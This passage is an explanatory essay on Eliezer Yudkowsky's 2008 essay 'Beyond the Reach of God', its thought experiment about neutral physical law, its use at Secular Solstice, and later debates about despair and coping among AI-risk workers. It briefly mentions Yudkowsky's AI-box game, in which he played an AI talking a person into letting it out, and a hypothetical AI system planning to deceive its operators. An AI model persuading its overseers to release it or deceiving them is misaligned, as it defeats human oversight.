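# Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Beyond the Reach of God" and the emotional life of existential-risk work

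## What the 2008 essay argues

*Beyond the Reach of God* is an essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, published online on 4 October 2008. He argues that nothing in physical law rules out an outcome, including human extinction, because people would find it too unfair or too horrible, and that anyone who wants to prevent such an outcome has to reason with this in mind. Some people who work on existential risk (a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future potential) have since drawn motivation from the essay, and speakers have read it aloud at the Secular Solstice, a yearly midwinter ceremony. Critics who worry that this worldview leads to despair are mostly responding to Yudkowsky's later, much more pessimistic writing.

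### Yudkowsky and his mistake

In 2008 Yudkowsky was a self-taught AI theorist who had never attended college, according to *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, a Scientific American article by a journalist who interviewed him that year. He was already working on the dangers of AI. His chapter *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008) appeared in an Oxford volume on global catastrophes, and the 2006 draft listed his affiliation as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit in Palo Alto.

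He was also writing the Sequences, a series of blog essays on how people reason and where they go wrong. Most of them date from 2006 to 2009, and they later came out as a book. In early October 2008 he was posting one a day on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. Later that year the two debated the future of AI online. The rationalist community grew around these essays and the forum LessWrong.

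*Beyond the Reach of God* belongs to a group of autobiographical essays about an error Yudkowsky made, which he had described four days earlier in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. In late 2002 he realized that the AI designs he had proposed in 1997, so far as they made sense at all, would have ended in disaster. He was careful with his own life and always wore a seat belt, but he had felt that the future was indestructible. He accepted that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, yet assumed that if humanity survived, the Singularity (the arrival of minds smarter than human ones) would follow and would be too intelligent to go wrong. Even after he began to take AI safety seriously, he could weigh the risk of a fundamental mistake and argue for tolerating it without the risk ever feeling real to him.

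He suspected the same of other AI researchers. They could vividly imagine a rival beating them or their venture capital running out, but he thought they weren't frightened in the same way by the possibility that their own error could kill six billion people.

### The thought experiment

Yudkowsky, who grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family, starts from God as he pictured him in childhood. This God does not grant every wish. He will not fetch a lemonade from the refrigerator, and a sensible parent might not either. But few loving parents would let a car run over their toddler, however much they want a self-reliant child, and God likewise steps in once things become horrible enough. People can argue about where that threshold lies, but a child takes for granted that there is one. Yudkowsky's clearest example of something beyond it is the complete annihilation of a mind.

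He then asks whether someone could get out of God's reach by building a world inside a computer. His example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. Life has no players. It consists of a grid of square cells, each of them live or dead, and the state of a cell at the next tick depends only on how many of its eight neighbours are live now:

- with exactly three live neighbours, the cell will be live;
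- with exactly two, it stays as it is;
- with any other number, it will be dead.

Two live cells side by side on an otherwise empty grid have one live neighbour each, so both die. The empty cells around them have at most two live neighbours and stay empty, so nothing is left after one tick. In a square of four live cells, each has three live neighbours, and the square lasts for ever. Only the count of neighbours matters, so the two cells would die even if they encoded part of a creature's memory or the last thing keeping it alive.

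Life is Turing-complete, meaning that suitable patterns on a large enough grid can carry out any computation that a computer can. Yudkowsky infers that the grid could contain beings with minds. This assumes that a mind is a kind of computation, which some commenters replied that a theist who believes in immaterial souls would not accept.

Suppose somebody runs such a program and its rules lead to the endless torture of a being on the grid. In a world with God, the being is still safe, because the program runs on a real machine and God can alter the transistors. So Yudkowsky asks instead what the result *would* be, given a certain starting pattern and certain rules. The answer is a mathematical fact, like the product of two large numbers. God could stop every computer on Earth from displaying it, but he could not change it without making a contradiction true.

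Nobody watches over the world described in that answer. If its inhabitants fall ill, it is because viruses happened to evolve, not to teach them a lesson. The equivalent of Genghis Khan can murder a million people, grow rich and live more happily than most. God would at least have made the Khan somewhat gloomy, but in this world he is happy if the rules make him so. His victims may be innocent and may pray, but they escape "only if the right cells happen to be 0 or 1".

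Yudkowsky then asks whether the what-if world is starting to sound familiar, and answers that we live in it. Each event follows from physical laws, which don't take fairness into account and aren't suspended even in really extreme cases. He calls this neutrality.

Yudkowsky asks the reader to recognise that our world resembles the grid, but he does not try to prove it. A believer can follow the thought experiment and still deny the resemblance. An atheist commenter pointed out that God might leave the grid alone and carry the victims' souls off to heaven, where nobody inside the grid could observe the rescue. Another reader paraphrased the message as "act as though God won't save you", which is closer to what Yudkowsky defends than any claim to have refuted religion.

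A commenter made a more technical complaint, quoting the computer scientist John McCarthy. McCarthy had hoped that the simplest possible universal computer would reveal something about the nature of computation, but he found that simpler machines needed more elaborate encodings. By the same reasoning, the commenter argued, we can't infer from the simplicity of Life's rules whether its universe is fair. A sentient being in Life would need an enormous starting pattern, which would bring its own higher-level rules of thought and feeling. Those higher-level rules might make a remorseless tyrant impossible. The commenter thought this implausible but held that Life's three basic rules could not exclude it. Someone replied that any such constraint would be a property of people and societies, not of basic physics. Both points seem right. The historical record, however, rules out a built-in limit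 on cruelty. Yudkowsky relies on that record too when he describes reading William Shirer's history of Nazi Germany, horrified but not disbelieving, because he already knew that "there wasn't a single protection against it".

### Unbelievers who still feel protected

Yudkowsky's main target is atheists, many of whom, he writes, "still think as if certain things are not allowed". They feel sure that a modern liberal democracy would never legalise torture, that technology has done too much good for any single invention to outweigh it, and that history's trend towards positive-sum exchanges, from which every side gains, can never reverse. Yudkowsky says that such people treat democracy, technology and this trend as sacred, which means they believe these things cannot lead to anything really bad, or at least not without some compensation. He had once thought of humanity's survival in the same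 way.

People can also treat rationality as a protector, by feeling that a rational enough person must always find a way out. But a twelfth-century peasant could do nothing to avoid annihilation, even with a perfect understanding of the situation.

Yudkowsky thinks this habit even lies behind quick dismissals of cryonics, the freezing of dead bodies in the hope of later revival. In his view, it would be absurd for a programmer with a life-insurance policy to reach the far future while Einstein rots in a grave, and people treat the absurd as impossible. As a remedy, he proposes that before arguing about how probable a dreadful event is, a person should be able to picture at least one lawful universe in which it happens.

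Yudkowsky's longest example is the Second World War. If Hitler's parents had conceived a child an hour earlier, a different sperm would have fertilised the egg and Adolf Hitler would not have existed. Yudkowsky says it is unreasonable to reply, as many people do, that someone else would have taken Hitler's place and the war would have happened anyway. He concludes from his reading that Hitler's personality drove events, often against the advice of his generals. He thinks people doubt this mainly because they refuse to accept that millions of deaths could depend on something so small.

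This claim drew the most detailed attack in 2008. A commenter pointed out that John Maynard Keynes had warned in 1919 that the Treaty of Versailles was preparing another war, when Hitler was still an obscure police informer. The commenter argued that Europe was so primed for war that something else would have started it without him. A reply, apparently from Yudkowsky, narrowed the claim. He had not meant that Germany would have stayed peaceful without Hitler, only that the century would have gone substantially differently and that the war might not have happened. The critic then said that they did not dispute the general thesis, that nothing in history was strictly inevitable, and that Napoleon would have been a better example, because without him revolutionary France might have settled down without twenty years of war.

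The exchange weakens Yudkowsky's example more than his argument, but it also exposes a flaw in how he diagnoses his opponents. The critic thought war was likely because of reparations and economic ruin, which doesn't require believing that the universe forbids large effects from small causes. Someone can also expect a *good* outcome for ordinary reasons, such as the existence of courts, elections and a free press. It makes sense to ask how often these mechanisms fail. Yudkowsky's argument applies to people who feel safe but cannot name the mechanism that keeps them safe.

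### Possible and probable

Even if a reader accepts that nothing forbids extinction, the thought experiment doesn't give a probability for it. A short calculation shows what the thought experiment can and cannot change.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. When new evidence arrives, we multiply the odds by the probability of seeing that evidence if the event is coming, divided by the probability of seeing it otherwise. If that ratio is 1,000, which would be very strong evidence of catastrophe, a prior probability of 1% goes from odds of 1 to 99 to odds of 1,000 to 99, a probability of about 91%. A prior of zero means odds of zero, which the same evidence leaves at zero.

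In log odds, the logarithm of the odds, the same evidence simply adds 3 (using base 10):

| Probability before | Log odds before | Log odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | minus infinity | minus infinity | 0 |
| 1 in a million | −6 | −3 | about 0.1% |
| 1% | about −2 | about +1 | about 91% |

Yudkowsky had made the general point earlier in 2008. According to LessWrong's summary of his posts from that year, no evidence can change a probability of 1, and reaching that probability would take an infinite amount of evidence. The same holds for zero. If asked, few people would give extinction a probability of exactly zero, and Yudkowsky stresses that his own optimism was never an explicit belief. But it had the same effect as a probability of zero, because he could always construct another argument for going ahead.

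The reader in the middle row can agree with every line of the essay, start from one in a million, see the same alarming evidence and still end at one in a thousand. The Game of Life doesn't help anyone choose between one in a million and one in a hundred as a starting probability, and the evidence has to come from somewhere else.

Hanson raised this in the comments. He accepted that terrible things can happen for little reason, but added that "we still want positive arguments to convince us to assign large probabilities". Yudkowsky answered "fair enough", but said that no amount of argument would convince someone in *zettai daijobu da yo* mode (Japanese for roughly "everything will definitely be all right"). His answer describes people in the top row of the table, while Hanson's demand applies to everyone in the rows below. The essay does not provide the arguments Hanson wanted. The case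 that AI in particular is likely to cause a catastrophe needs its own premises about AI.

### What Yudkowsky tells readers to feel

The essay opens with a warning that it is "a tad gloomier than usual". Yudkowsky suggests that readers who want to keep their biases for the sake of happiness consider stopping there, unless they have "something to protect", his phrase for a person or cause that matters more to them than their own comfort.

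Near the end, Yudkowsky repeats the advice in practical terms. He says people who value happiness above everything should think about the subject just long enough to sign up for cryonics, perhaps donate to an organisation that works on existential risk, buy health insurance and wear a seat belt. Then they should stop, since "meditating on the fragility of life isn't going to help".

He also offers some hope, because he does not "want to create needless despair". People can't change the laws of physics, but they could arrange matter to build guardrails and padding into the part of the universe that their actions can still affect. Children might still burn a finger, but no car would ever run them over. A superintelligence, a mind able to "think a trillion thoughts without a misstep", would find the raw universe far less threatening than humans do. But humans have to build such a mind first,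 in a world without padding, where nobody has matched the difficulty of the task to their skill and a single failure may be fatal. Yudkowsky writes that not every rationalist needs these thoughts, but that anyone planning to confront "an uncalibrated challenge of instant death" must not avoid them.

This is an instruction about what to believe and keep in view. Yudkowsky does not tell anyone to despair, and he does not treat distress as proof of having understood. He predicts that some commenter will object to the darkness and list the lovely things about a neutral universe, and he presents this as the same error, the feeling that life may be dark but only up to a point. So a reader who only thinks the tone is bad for people has no obvious way to say so without seeming to prove him right.

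One commenter accepted that there is no protection and that the universe is allowed to be horrible, but argued that despair changes none of that. Babies cry because crying brings adults, the commenter wrote, and in this case "we are the only adults", so it would be better to ask what one can do. A later reader objected that a feeling isn't pointless merely because it changes nothing, and another answered that despair does change something, since people in despair stop acting. Yudkowsky came closest to replying elsewhere in the thread, where he said he intended to fix the universe, or at least to throw some padding over his own region of it, and was "not just complaining". He and the first commenter agreed on what to do about the universe's neutrality but differed on whether the news had to be sad.

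Readers reported different reactions to the essay. One had gone through the same reasoning years before and was no less happy for it, but judged risks differently from most people. Another found the world a bit scarier and expected to forget about it soon. A later reader of the series described being physically terrified, and someone else thanked Yudkowsky for the solace of finding that another person saw the world this way. In *SEQ RERUN: Beyond the Reach of God*, a 2012 thread for rereading the essay, a commenter compared its outlook to the cosmic bleakness of H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories and thought the plan to fix the universe sounded "completely insane". Commenters are not a representative sample of readers, so these comments don't show how common each reaction was.

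The essay closes by asking what rules a child should follow to solve an adult problem. One reader asked what ordinary followers of the blog should be doing, and hoped it involved more than giving money to the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky replied that non-profits doing skilled work find it extraordinarily difficult to use volunteers, and that people prefer to offer time instead of money. He asked anyone who knew a solution to share it.

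## How the essay became a source of motivation

Within days of posting *Beyond the Reach of God*, Yudkowsky began to answer the question that closes it. On 6, 7 and 8 October 2008 he posted three essays about effort, each linking back to it. *Becoming Stronger*, the last volume of the collected Sequences, groups them under the title "Challenging the Difficult".

### Effort without a guarantee

In *On Doing the Impossible*, Yudkowsky writes that people who call something impossible occasionally have a mathematical proof in mind, but usually mean "I can't see any way to do that", which a few years of study can change. In 1998 he told Brian Atkins, later the founding funder of the Singularity Institute, that the AI he had proposed would take a Manhattan Project and thirty years. A year or two later he thought a small organisation could make a start. At first he had also ignored the problem of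 making such an AI friendly to humans, because he considered it impossible. Taking it on added to his workload, but the work had always been necessary, whether or not he felt able to do it.

The next day, in *Make an Extraordinary Effort*, Yudkowsky compared desperate effort with extraordinary effort. Desperate effort means pushing as hard as possible in a familiar way, which may be enough to lift a heavy weight but not a truck. To lift a truck, a person has to try something that nobody taught them. People had told him that work on AI safety was futile because a corporation or an army would build the first advanced AI. He replied that even if he believed that, he would try to change the outcome. He warned that unusual methods are riskier, since a creative idea that goes wrong can hurt bystanders too.

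On 8 October Yudkowsky turned the advice into a slogan, "shut up and do the impossible", and illustrated it with a game he had played for money. He played an AI locked in a computer and tried to talk another person into letting it out. He won the first three games, lost the next two and then stopped, because he didn't like the person he became when he was losing. For problems that seem impossible, he advises people to keep every reason for expecting failure in view and still intend to succeed. He does not tell them to raise their estimate of success. Someone who did so might make a poor effort, he wrote, "secure in the faith that the universe is fair enough" to reward it.

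This last remark ties the advice to neutrality. If physical law doesn't prevent horrors, it doesn't guarantee that hard work will succeed either, so a person can do everything right and still lose. Neutrality alone therefore removes a reason to relax without giving anyone a reason to work harder. For that, a person must also believe that something precious is in danger and that their own actions could make a difference, as the twelfth-century peasant's could not. One commenter even used neutrality to argue against praising effort, pointing out that outcomes depend on whether people get cause and effect right, not on how hard they work.

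Yudkowsky wrote that most people should nearly always stick to the possible, and that anyone who can't bear the thought of losing years on a failed attempt should do something else. He offered less advice on how to bear the strain. One reader said that the tension between "impossible" and "do it anyway" made their brain seize up in panic, and asked how to calm down. Yudkowsky answered with Douglas Adams's "Don't panic", adding that someone who couldn't manage even that wouldn't have much luck with the extraordinary parts. Another reader, who had been rather smug in thinking Yudkowsky's life's mission impossible, said the post had blown them away and that they would use its message.

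### Citations and testimony

The page for *Beyond the Reach of God* lists about 130 posts and comments that link to it from LessWrong and the EA Forum, a related site for the effective altruism movement. About ten are Yudkowsky's own essays from the next few months. Others include reading lists, arguments about religion, a collection of mental-health resources for people worried about alignment, and a critique of a diet writer. A link shows that someone found the essay relevant, but only a first-person account of what changed can show that it moved anyone.

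*Swimming Upstream* (2018) is partly such an account. Its author, Alex Turner, is now a research scientist at Google DeepMind, but in early 2018 he was a second-year doctoral student in computational chemistry who had just finished the Sequences. He applied for an internship at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI before he had read any results in AI safety. Around the same time, he attended a workshop at the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that teaches reasoning skills, and told Anna Salamon about his interest in safety. She asked why, in that case, he was working on molecules. He got the internship, but changing fields meant leaving a paid research position with no promise of funding after the summer. Turner asked many people for advice, imagined that the move had failed a year later and looked for the causes, and then found a new advisor.

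Turner writes that he had faced "the specter of an impossible, unfair challenge" and the idea that everyone he cared about could be in serious trouble if nobody acted. This is very close to Yudkowsky's argument, applied to a career. Turner credits nearly every change he made to deliberate use of the Sequences, and says he had each reference in mind at the time rather than adding it later. But he links to many essays, and the workshop and Salamon's question also pushed him. His account is good evidence that Yudkowsky's writing as a whole moved him, but weaker evidence that this essay in particular did.

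Turner returned to the subject in *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (2022). He was still proud of the switch, and remembered thinking that he would rather be expelled than miss the internship. He also described a second realisation, that "everyone is allowed to die to AI", which echoes Yudkowsky's use of "allowed", though Turner does not credit the essay for it. The thought made him less afraid of looking silly. He gave a colleague's new theory about a 5% chance of leading fairly directly to a solution to alignment, and decided that was enough to stake some of his reputation on promoting it. However, he regretted deferring to high-status thinkers and trying to catch up with Yudkowsky and others. He had also cast himself as an "upstart alignment researcher", and felt dejected when a hand injury stopped him typing and disrupted that self-image.

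*Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* (2023) uses the essay to explain other people's inaction. It begins with a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers in which 48% of respondents gave at least a one-in-ten chance to an extremely bad long-term outcome from advanced AI, such as extinction, yet few of them seemed to act accordingly. The author suggests that researchers treat a smarter-than-human AI as just another ordinary system, and quotes at length Yudkowsky's passages on sacred things and on challenges that aren't calibrated to our abilities.

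This use of the essay avoids the weakness Hanson pointed out, because the probabilities come from the researchers themselves. But the survey had a response rate of only 17%, and worried researchers may have been more likely to answer. A commenter also doubted that people who say "10%" really believe it. These people might think in only a few rough levels of probability, or might have widened their estimates to avoid sounding too certain. If so, they could be calm without any hidden faith that the universe protects them.

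Commentary on current events still cites the essay. Zvi Mowshowitz links to it in *Three Labs With a Plan and A Memorandum* (June 2026), nearly eighteen years after Yudkowsky wrote it. The piece discusses a US presidential memorandum on AI and OpenAI's plan for making advanced AI benefit everyone. Mowshowitz complains that one document mentions catastrophic risk but not extinction, and treats the wrong humans commanding AI as the only thing to fear. He cites the essay as part of a policy argument, not to explain what led him to his views.

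### The Secular Solstice

Many people have encountered the essay by hearing it in a dark room at Secular Solstice, a winter gathering started by Raymond Arnold. Arnold, a Catholic turned humanist, wanted a winter tradition that reflected his new worldview. One evening in December 2011, he and 19 friends crammed into a New York apartment lit by oil lamps, plasma balls and lightsabers, Hayden Royster reports in *At Bay Area's Secular Solstice, Rationalists Grapple with AI Doomsday* for Religion News Service. According to the organisers' website, Secular Solstice, the friends gradually put out the lights until one candle remained, and told stories about a cold universe and the people who had worked to make it less cold. Then they put out the candle, spent a moment in complete darkness and lit everything again. Fifty people came the next year and 150 the year after.

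On 6 December 2011, Arnold posted an abridgement of *Beyond the Reach of God* for reading aloud. The essay became a common choice for the Moment of Darkness, the point in the ceremony when the lights are out and someone gives the bleakest reading. Other communities have adapted this format. An organiser in New Zealand planned a gathering for about twenty people that combined the essay's themes with Matariki, the Māori midwinter festival, and included half an hour in a circle in the dark.

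Someone who reads the essay alone is left with an unanswered question. At a Solstice, people hear it together and know that the dark part will be over within minutes. Daniel Speyer's *What is Solstice?* (2024) describes the purpose as facing frightening things "squarely, and together" and then making it back. After the darkness, people sing about what humanity has built and might still build.

The planned return to light fits awkwardly with Yudkowsky's complaint about people who accept darkness only up to a point. The organisers do set a limit, but it applies only to the evening. The speaker in the dark is supposed to end with good reasons to hope and keep trying, but nobody has to promise that trying will work.

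The Bay Area ceremony of 6 December 2025 tested this severely. Arnold had left the planning to others for years, but he came back to host because AI was developing so quickly. He warned people beforehand that they would be facing human extinction as something close and concrete. Nearly 500 people came, including researchers from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The items grew more sombre and the chandeliers dimmed a little with each one, until Arnold sat on the edge of the dark stage and told the audience, "I don't think we're gonna make it." He thought this could be the last Solstice.

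From there the songs and speeches grew more defiant, and the lights came up again. Robert Miles, an AI safety researcher who makes YouTube videos, adapted C. S. Lewis's 1948 essay about living under the threat of nuclear war, and hoped that AI would find people working, singing and playing with children. Yudkowsky said from the audience that "going insane because the world is ending is a skill issue". The evening ended with a song in which humans travel beyond Earth and wave goodbye to a dying sun.

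Some attendees called the event healing, while a small minority told Arnold they felt alienated or annoyed. This feedback comes from people who chose to attend and reply, and it doesn't show whether anyone felt or worked better a month later. Royster also reports that Arnold thought the event had been important to do once, but that making pessimism about AI the focus every year would not be healthy.

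### A speech about coping

Gretta Duleba worked as a therapist for years before joining the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. Her Solstice speech, *For every ailment under the sun*, offers practical help with fear, which Yudkowsky's "Don't panic" did not. The title comes from a nursery rhyme whose advice is to look for a remedy if there is one and never mind if there is none.

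Duleba asks her listeners to separate what they can control from what they can't. For most individuals, she says, existential risk is mainly something they can't control and need to accept. Acceptance, for her, means seeing how limited one's part is and letting oneself grieve, without avoiding the grief or dwelling in it. When she thinks about her three children's lives being cut short, she can barely breathe. But she has noticed that the pain peaks and then recedes, and that her children are alive now.

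She tells people to keep striving at something, even if it has nothing to do with AI. They can improve their own corner of the world and will be glad they did, whether or not humanity survives. She also suggests making plenty of time for play now instead of working for a reward decades away, which she thinks is probably good advice even for people who don't expect the world to end.

Duleba's rhyme seems to contradict Yudkowsky, who warned that people say "impossible" when they merely see no solution. A talented researcher who decides too early that alignment has "no remedy" might give up work that could have helped. Duleba admits that it is hard to tell which problems have a remedy, and she encourages people to work on the big threats if they have a productive way to do so. Yudkowsky told most people not to attempt the impossible, so the two disagree less about who should take on the problem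 than about what to tell everyone else. Duleba gives them explicit permission to do other things and enjoy them.

### A Christian's objection

Jeffrey Heninger, a Christian who works in AI safety, wrote in 2024 about attending a Solstice and feeling that he did not belong. He objected to the ceremony's main story and to its barbs at religion. One song casts religious people as the enemies of the person who discovers fire, and Heninger saw no strong reason to think that prehistoric religion worked that way. In later discussion, he argued that hostility to outsiders damages a community's thinking and its ethics, because members find it easier to dismiss people who share their views but not their culture. He didn't expect the main story to change and hoped for smaller improvements.

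A regular attendee who had organised small Solstices in Boston replied that the feeling of not belonging was accurate. The attendee saw Yudkowsky's essay as the emotional core of the Moment of Darkness, and took its message to be that neither you nor humanity has "plot armor", the protection that keeps a story's hero alive because the plot needs them. The attendee added that Christianity teaches that people do have it. Under that teaching, a dying patient's death isn't final, and no AI researcher's mistake can really kill everyone. The attendee therefore thought that a ceremony preaching acceptance instead of striving would defeat its own purpose.

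The reply explains why the organisers can't simply make the central reading friendlier to believers. It is less convincing about what believers must feel, since Heninger was a Christian who took the danger from AI seriously enough to work on it. It also doesn't defend the barbs. Another participant pointed out that physicists reject the methods of philosophy without insulting philosophers in their papers, and that a community can reject religious belief in the same way.

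### Drive without guilt

For the rest of the year, people need a reason to keep going that doesn't depend on a ceremony, and guilt is an easy one to adopt. In *On Doing the Impossible*, Yudkowsky mentions calculating that 150,000 people die every day, and admits that his pride still hurts because he can't work fourteen hours a day on something so important. People who think this way can come to see every evening off as a failure.

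Nate Soares, who became head of MIRI in 2015, addressed the problem in *Replacing Guilt*, a series of blog posts from the mid-2010s. He argues that guilt is a poor long-term motive, and that people do better when they work for something they care about than when they obey a "should". Like Yudkowsky, he wants readers to look at a terrible world without inventing a reason why it must be tolerable. But he also says their mood should depend on their own circumstances and on what helps them act, rather than on the state of the world, so someone can think humanity is in grave danger and still be cheerful on an ordinary day.

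None of the posts listed as linking to *Beyond the Reach of God* is recognisably part of Soares's series. The list leaves out his own blog, where the series first appeared, so we can't tell from it whether he drew on the essay. The series clearly resembles the essay, but he and Yudkowsky worked together, and the shared ideas could have come from their conversations. Soares's advice also rests mainly on his own experience, and a reader whose guilt comes from depression may need treatment more than a better way of thinking about duty.

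## The dispute over despair since 2022

By 2022 Yudkowsky no longer expected success in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. On 1 April that year he posted a mock announcement that MIRI had adopted a new strategy, "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve the problem or even try very hard, so people should help it die with slightly more dignity.

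Yudkowsky's reasons concerned AI companies rather than the laws of physics. He thought that researchers who study the inner workings of AI models might, at best, warn that a system could be planning to deceive its operators. He expected that nobody would know how to fix it, and that managers would carry on because their rivals were close behind. If the more careful companies stopped, he thought, a less careful one would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

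The 2022 forecast goes much further than *Beyond the Reach of God*. In 2008 Yudkowsky denied that anything guarantees survival, but he did not predict failure. A reader can therefore accept all of the older essay and still think the forecast is wrong.

### Survival measured in bits

Yudkowsky saw that people become discouraged when doubling the chance of survival only takes it from roughly 0% to roughly 0%. He suggested that they stop investing their emotions in survival and try to raise humanity's log odds of survival instead. With logarithms to base 2, doubling the odds adds one bit.

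| Chance of survival | Odds before | Odds after | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 1 to 99 | 2 to 98 | 1.01 |
| 50% to 51% | 1 to 1 | 51 to 49 | 0.06 |
| 50% to about 67% | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 1.00 |

Going from 1% to 2% saves as many lives on average as going from 50% to 51%, but it adds nearly 18 times as many bits. The scale makes progress visible to someone who starts from a very low estimate.

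Measuring progress in bits doesn't change which project is best, as long as people work out the overall chance of survival before converting it to bits. Suppose the chance is 1%. One project would certainly raise it to 2%, while another has a one-in-ten chance of raising it to 50% and otherwise does nothing. The second project is much better because it gives an overall chance of 5.9%. But someone who averaged the bits would give it only 0.66 bits, compared with about 1 for the safe project, and choose the safe one.

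Yudkowsky did not mean that people should accept death peacefully, because that would not improve the log odds of survival. He admitted that he was working less hard than before. He had pushed himself hardest when survival looked about 50% likely, because effort makes the most difference at those odds, and had burned himself out to some degree.

He also warned against assuming that a favourite scheme will work because everyone is dead otherwise. People who reason like this rarely stop at one convenient assumption. After three, each with a one-in-ten chance, they are planning for a world with a probability of one in a thousand (if the assumptions are independent). He told readers not to lie about the danger or abandon their ethics for a plan that would fail anyway, and to have any breakdown in private or with a trusted friend. He thought that people who had kept facing reality would be best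 placed to use a lucky surprise if one came.

The date added some confusion. At the end, an imaginary questioner asks whether it is all an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answers "of course", then tells the questioner to decide which world to live in by working out what is true.

### Harmful to some readers, useful to others

One reader wrote that seeing so many votes for the post made them feel they were going crazy. They hadn't enjoyed it and didn't think it would make them happier, make them better at reducing the risk, or help anyone else. Another expected it to harm some readers psychologically but still thought Yudkowsky should be free to say what he believed.

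Someone else replied that the post had persuaded them to try to solve alignment. The post and a technical report whose strategy they considered unworkable had convinced them that nobody knew what to do and that they couldn't leave the problem to experts. They planned to spend four days looking for a way to formalise human values, and expected to continue as a hobby because they knew of no suitable employer in Europe. Others described a similar change of heart. The thread doesn't show whether any of them followed through.

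A popular objection was that helping humanity to die with dignity feels like giving up, regardless of the arithmetic. The commenter who raised it wanted a wonderful future and didn't expect to fight as hard for dignity. Another suggested replacing "dignity" with "heroism" throughout, which would leave the forecast and the log odds unchanged. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues advised people to try several attitudes and keep whichever worked for them. This seems sensible, since the readers mostly disagreed about what motivates people, and that can vary from person to person.

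### Other ways to face the same odds

So many people posted their own strategies that Scammell and DivineMango (2022) compiled them into a guide to mental health for people troubled by the alignment problem. A second edition in April 2023 listed more therapists and coaches.

One of the collected replies, by Jeffrey Ladish, takes its advice from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A losing player may still have "outs", cards that would rescue the game if drawn. Playing to your outs means identifying what could still save you and preparing to use it. Ladish agreed that winning was unlikely and thought his advice differed from Yudkowsky's in connotation, not strategy. "Dying with dignity" made him picture a terminally ill patient who is calm but no longer fighting. One weakness of his comparison is that an alignment researcher can't be sure any out exists, whereas a card player can know which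 cards are left in the deck.

Alex Turner, who writes on LessWrong as TurnTrout, argued that mood need not depend on P(doom), the probability a person assigns to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Even if the expected future is horrible, he argued, no theorem about ideal agents requires him to be miserable. He added that people don't live in a story, so they needn't behave like characters in a tragedy. Turner is right that a probability doesn't determine a mood, but it doesn't follow that grief is a mistake or that frightened people can stop being frightened by deciding to. Scammell and DivineMango also recommend an older essay in which Yudkowsky defends sadness about terrible events as rational.

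The guide also directs readers to *Beyond the Reach of God*, a strange choice for people in distress because Yudkowsky opens the essay by warning off readers who put happiness first. Scammell and DivineMango do say that these conversations can worsen existing mental-health conditions, and that an approach that helps one person may hurt another.

A commenter on the guide objected to its section on "heroic responsibility", an idea from Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel. Harry says that whatever happens is always his fault, and that trying his best is no excuse. The commenter had tried to live by this and had come to see themselves as evil, even partly demonic, because so many horrible things kept happening. Someone replied with a healthier idea than Harry's, that taking responsibility for a mess is different from having caused it, and gave the example of colleagues who stepped in to protect a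 building from heavy rain.

### Valentine on fear and doom

Valentine, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, left it in 2018. According to his LessWrong profile, he realised two years later that he had been using fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug". In "Here's the exit" (2022), he argued that much talk of AI doom on LessWrong works the same way. In his account, people have an old pain in their bodies that they can't bear to feel, so they cover it by thinking intensely about an outside threat.

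Valentine's evidence is the body's emergency response. A racing heart helps someone who must act within minutes, but if rushing around won't solve the problem, he wrote, a person in this state is living in a hallucination. He did not deny that AI is dangerous, but he thought frightened people make the problem worse. He advised people to notice the fear in their bodies a little at a time, "get sober", and only then work on the real problem.

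Some readers recognised themselves in Valentine's post. One said they had used thinking about AI strategy as an escape, and that learning to stop was a key step towards making progress. Others reported no such inner pain and still thought AI was likely to wipe out humanity. A reader who already shared much of Valentine's approach felt awful and helpless after skimming the post, and thought it taught people to distrust themselves all over again. Another objected to the choice between being drunk and sober, arguing that people have always done good work while still coming to terms with their emotions.

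A commenter tested the rule about minutes with an example. You are locked in a room and will die of thirst in a few days. The door has a five-digit code, and trying all 100,000 combinations at one per second would take almost 28 hours. No single minute matters, but you should still start soon. Someone replied that a pounding heart still wouldn't help you enter the digits. A danger can therefore be urgent without being immediate, and panic may be useless even then, but neither point supports calling the fear a hallucination.

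In *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025), Valentine added an account of how groups amplify fear. He suggested that many very clever people carry distress from before they could speak, and that talk of doom is their way of crying to be held. In his view, others respond by agreeing that everything is terrible, which feels a little like being heard but brings no comfort, so the talk becomes more extreme. He compared the result to a Shepard tone, which seems to rise for ever but actually loops. He proposed that people seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 felt much as it did in 2025.

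Valentine offered this only as a plausible guess, and a motive for a belief doesn't show that the belief is false. Yudkowsky had explained optimism in a similar way in 2008, when he traced optimists' confidence to a hidden faith that some things aren't allowed to happen. Neither diagnosis helps estimate how dangerous AI is. One commenter found it implausible that so many accomplished researchers had a childhood trauma that clouded their judgement on this subject alone. Valentine replied that he wasn't dismissing the risk, only saying that strong emotions make it harder to see what is true.

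That more modest claim is reasonable, because fear can affect which evidence people notice, whom they listen to and what they do, even when the danger is real. In Valentine's best example, alarm helps people in a burning house, but people whose house is sinking into quicksand over decades can't stay alarmed that long and will end up exhausted as well as trapped. He had also seen frightened colleagues excuse deceit and treat outsiders as irrelevant.

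It is harder to test whether fear has distorted the forecasts. One commenter noted that most people with fairly short timelines expected transformative AI some time after 2028, so an uneventful 2028 would refute few of them. Another said that a delay would be little evidence of how dangerous superintelligence will be when it arrives. Valentine accepted that forecasts that keep proving too early would be a slow and noisy sign of distorted thinking. A participant in the same discussion who co-wrote AI 2027, a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress, said that their own timeline had lengthened by about a year and that this had been "really nice, psychologically". This suggests that the community can become less frightened, but one person's change of mind is weak evidence.

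### Carlsmith's "deep atheism"

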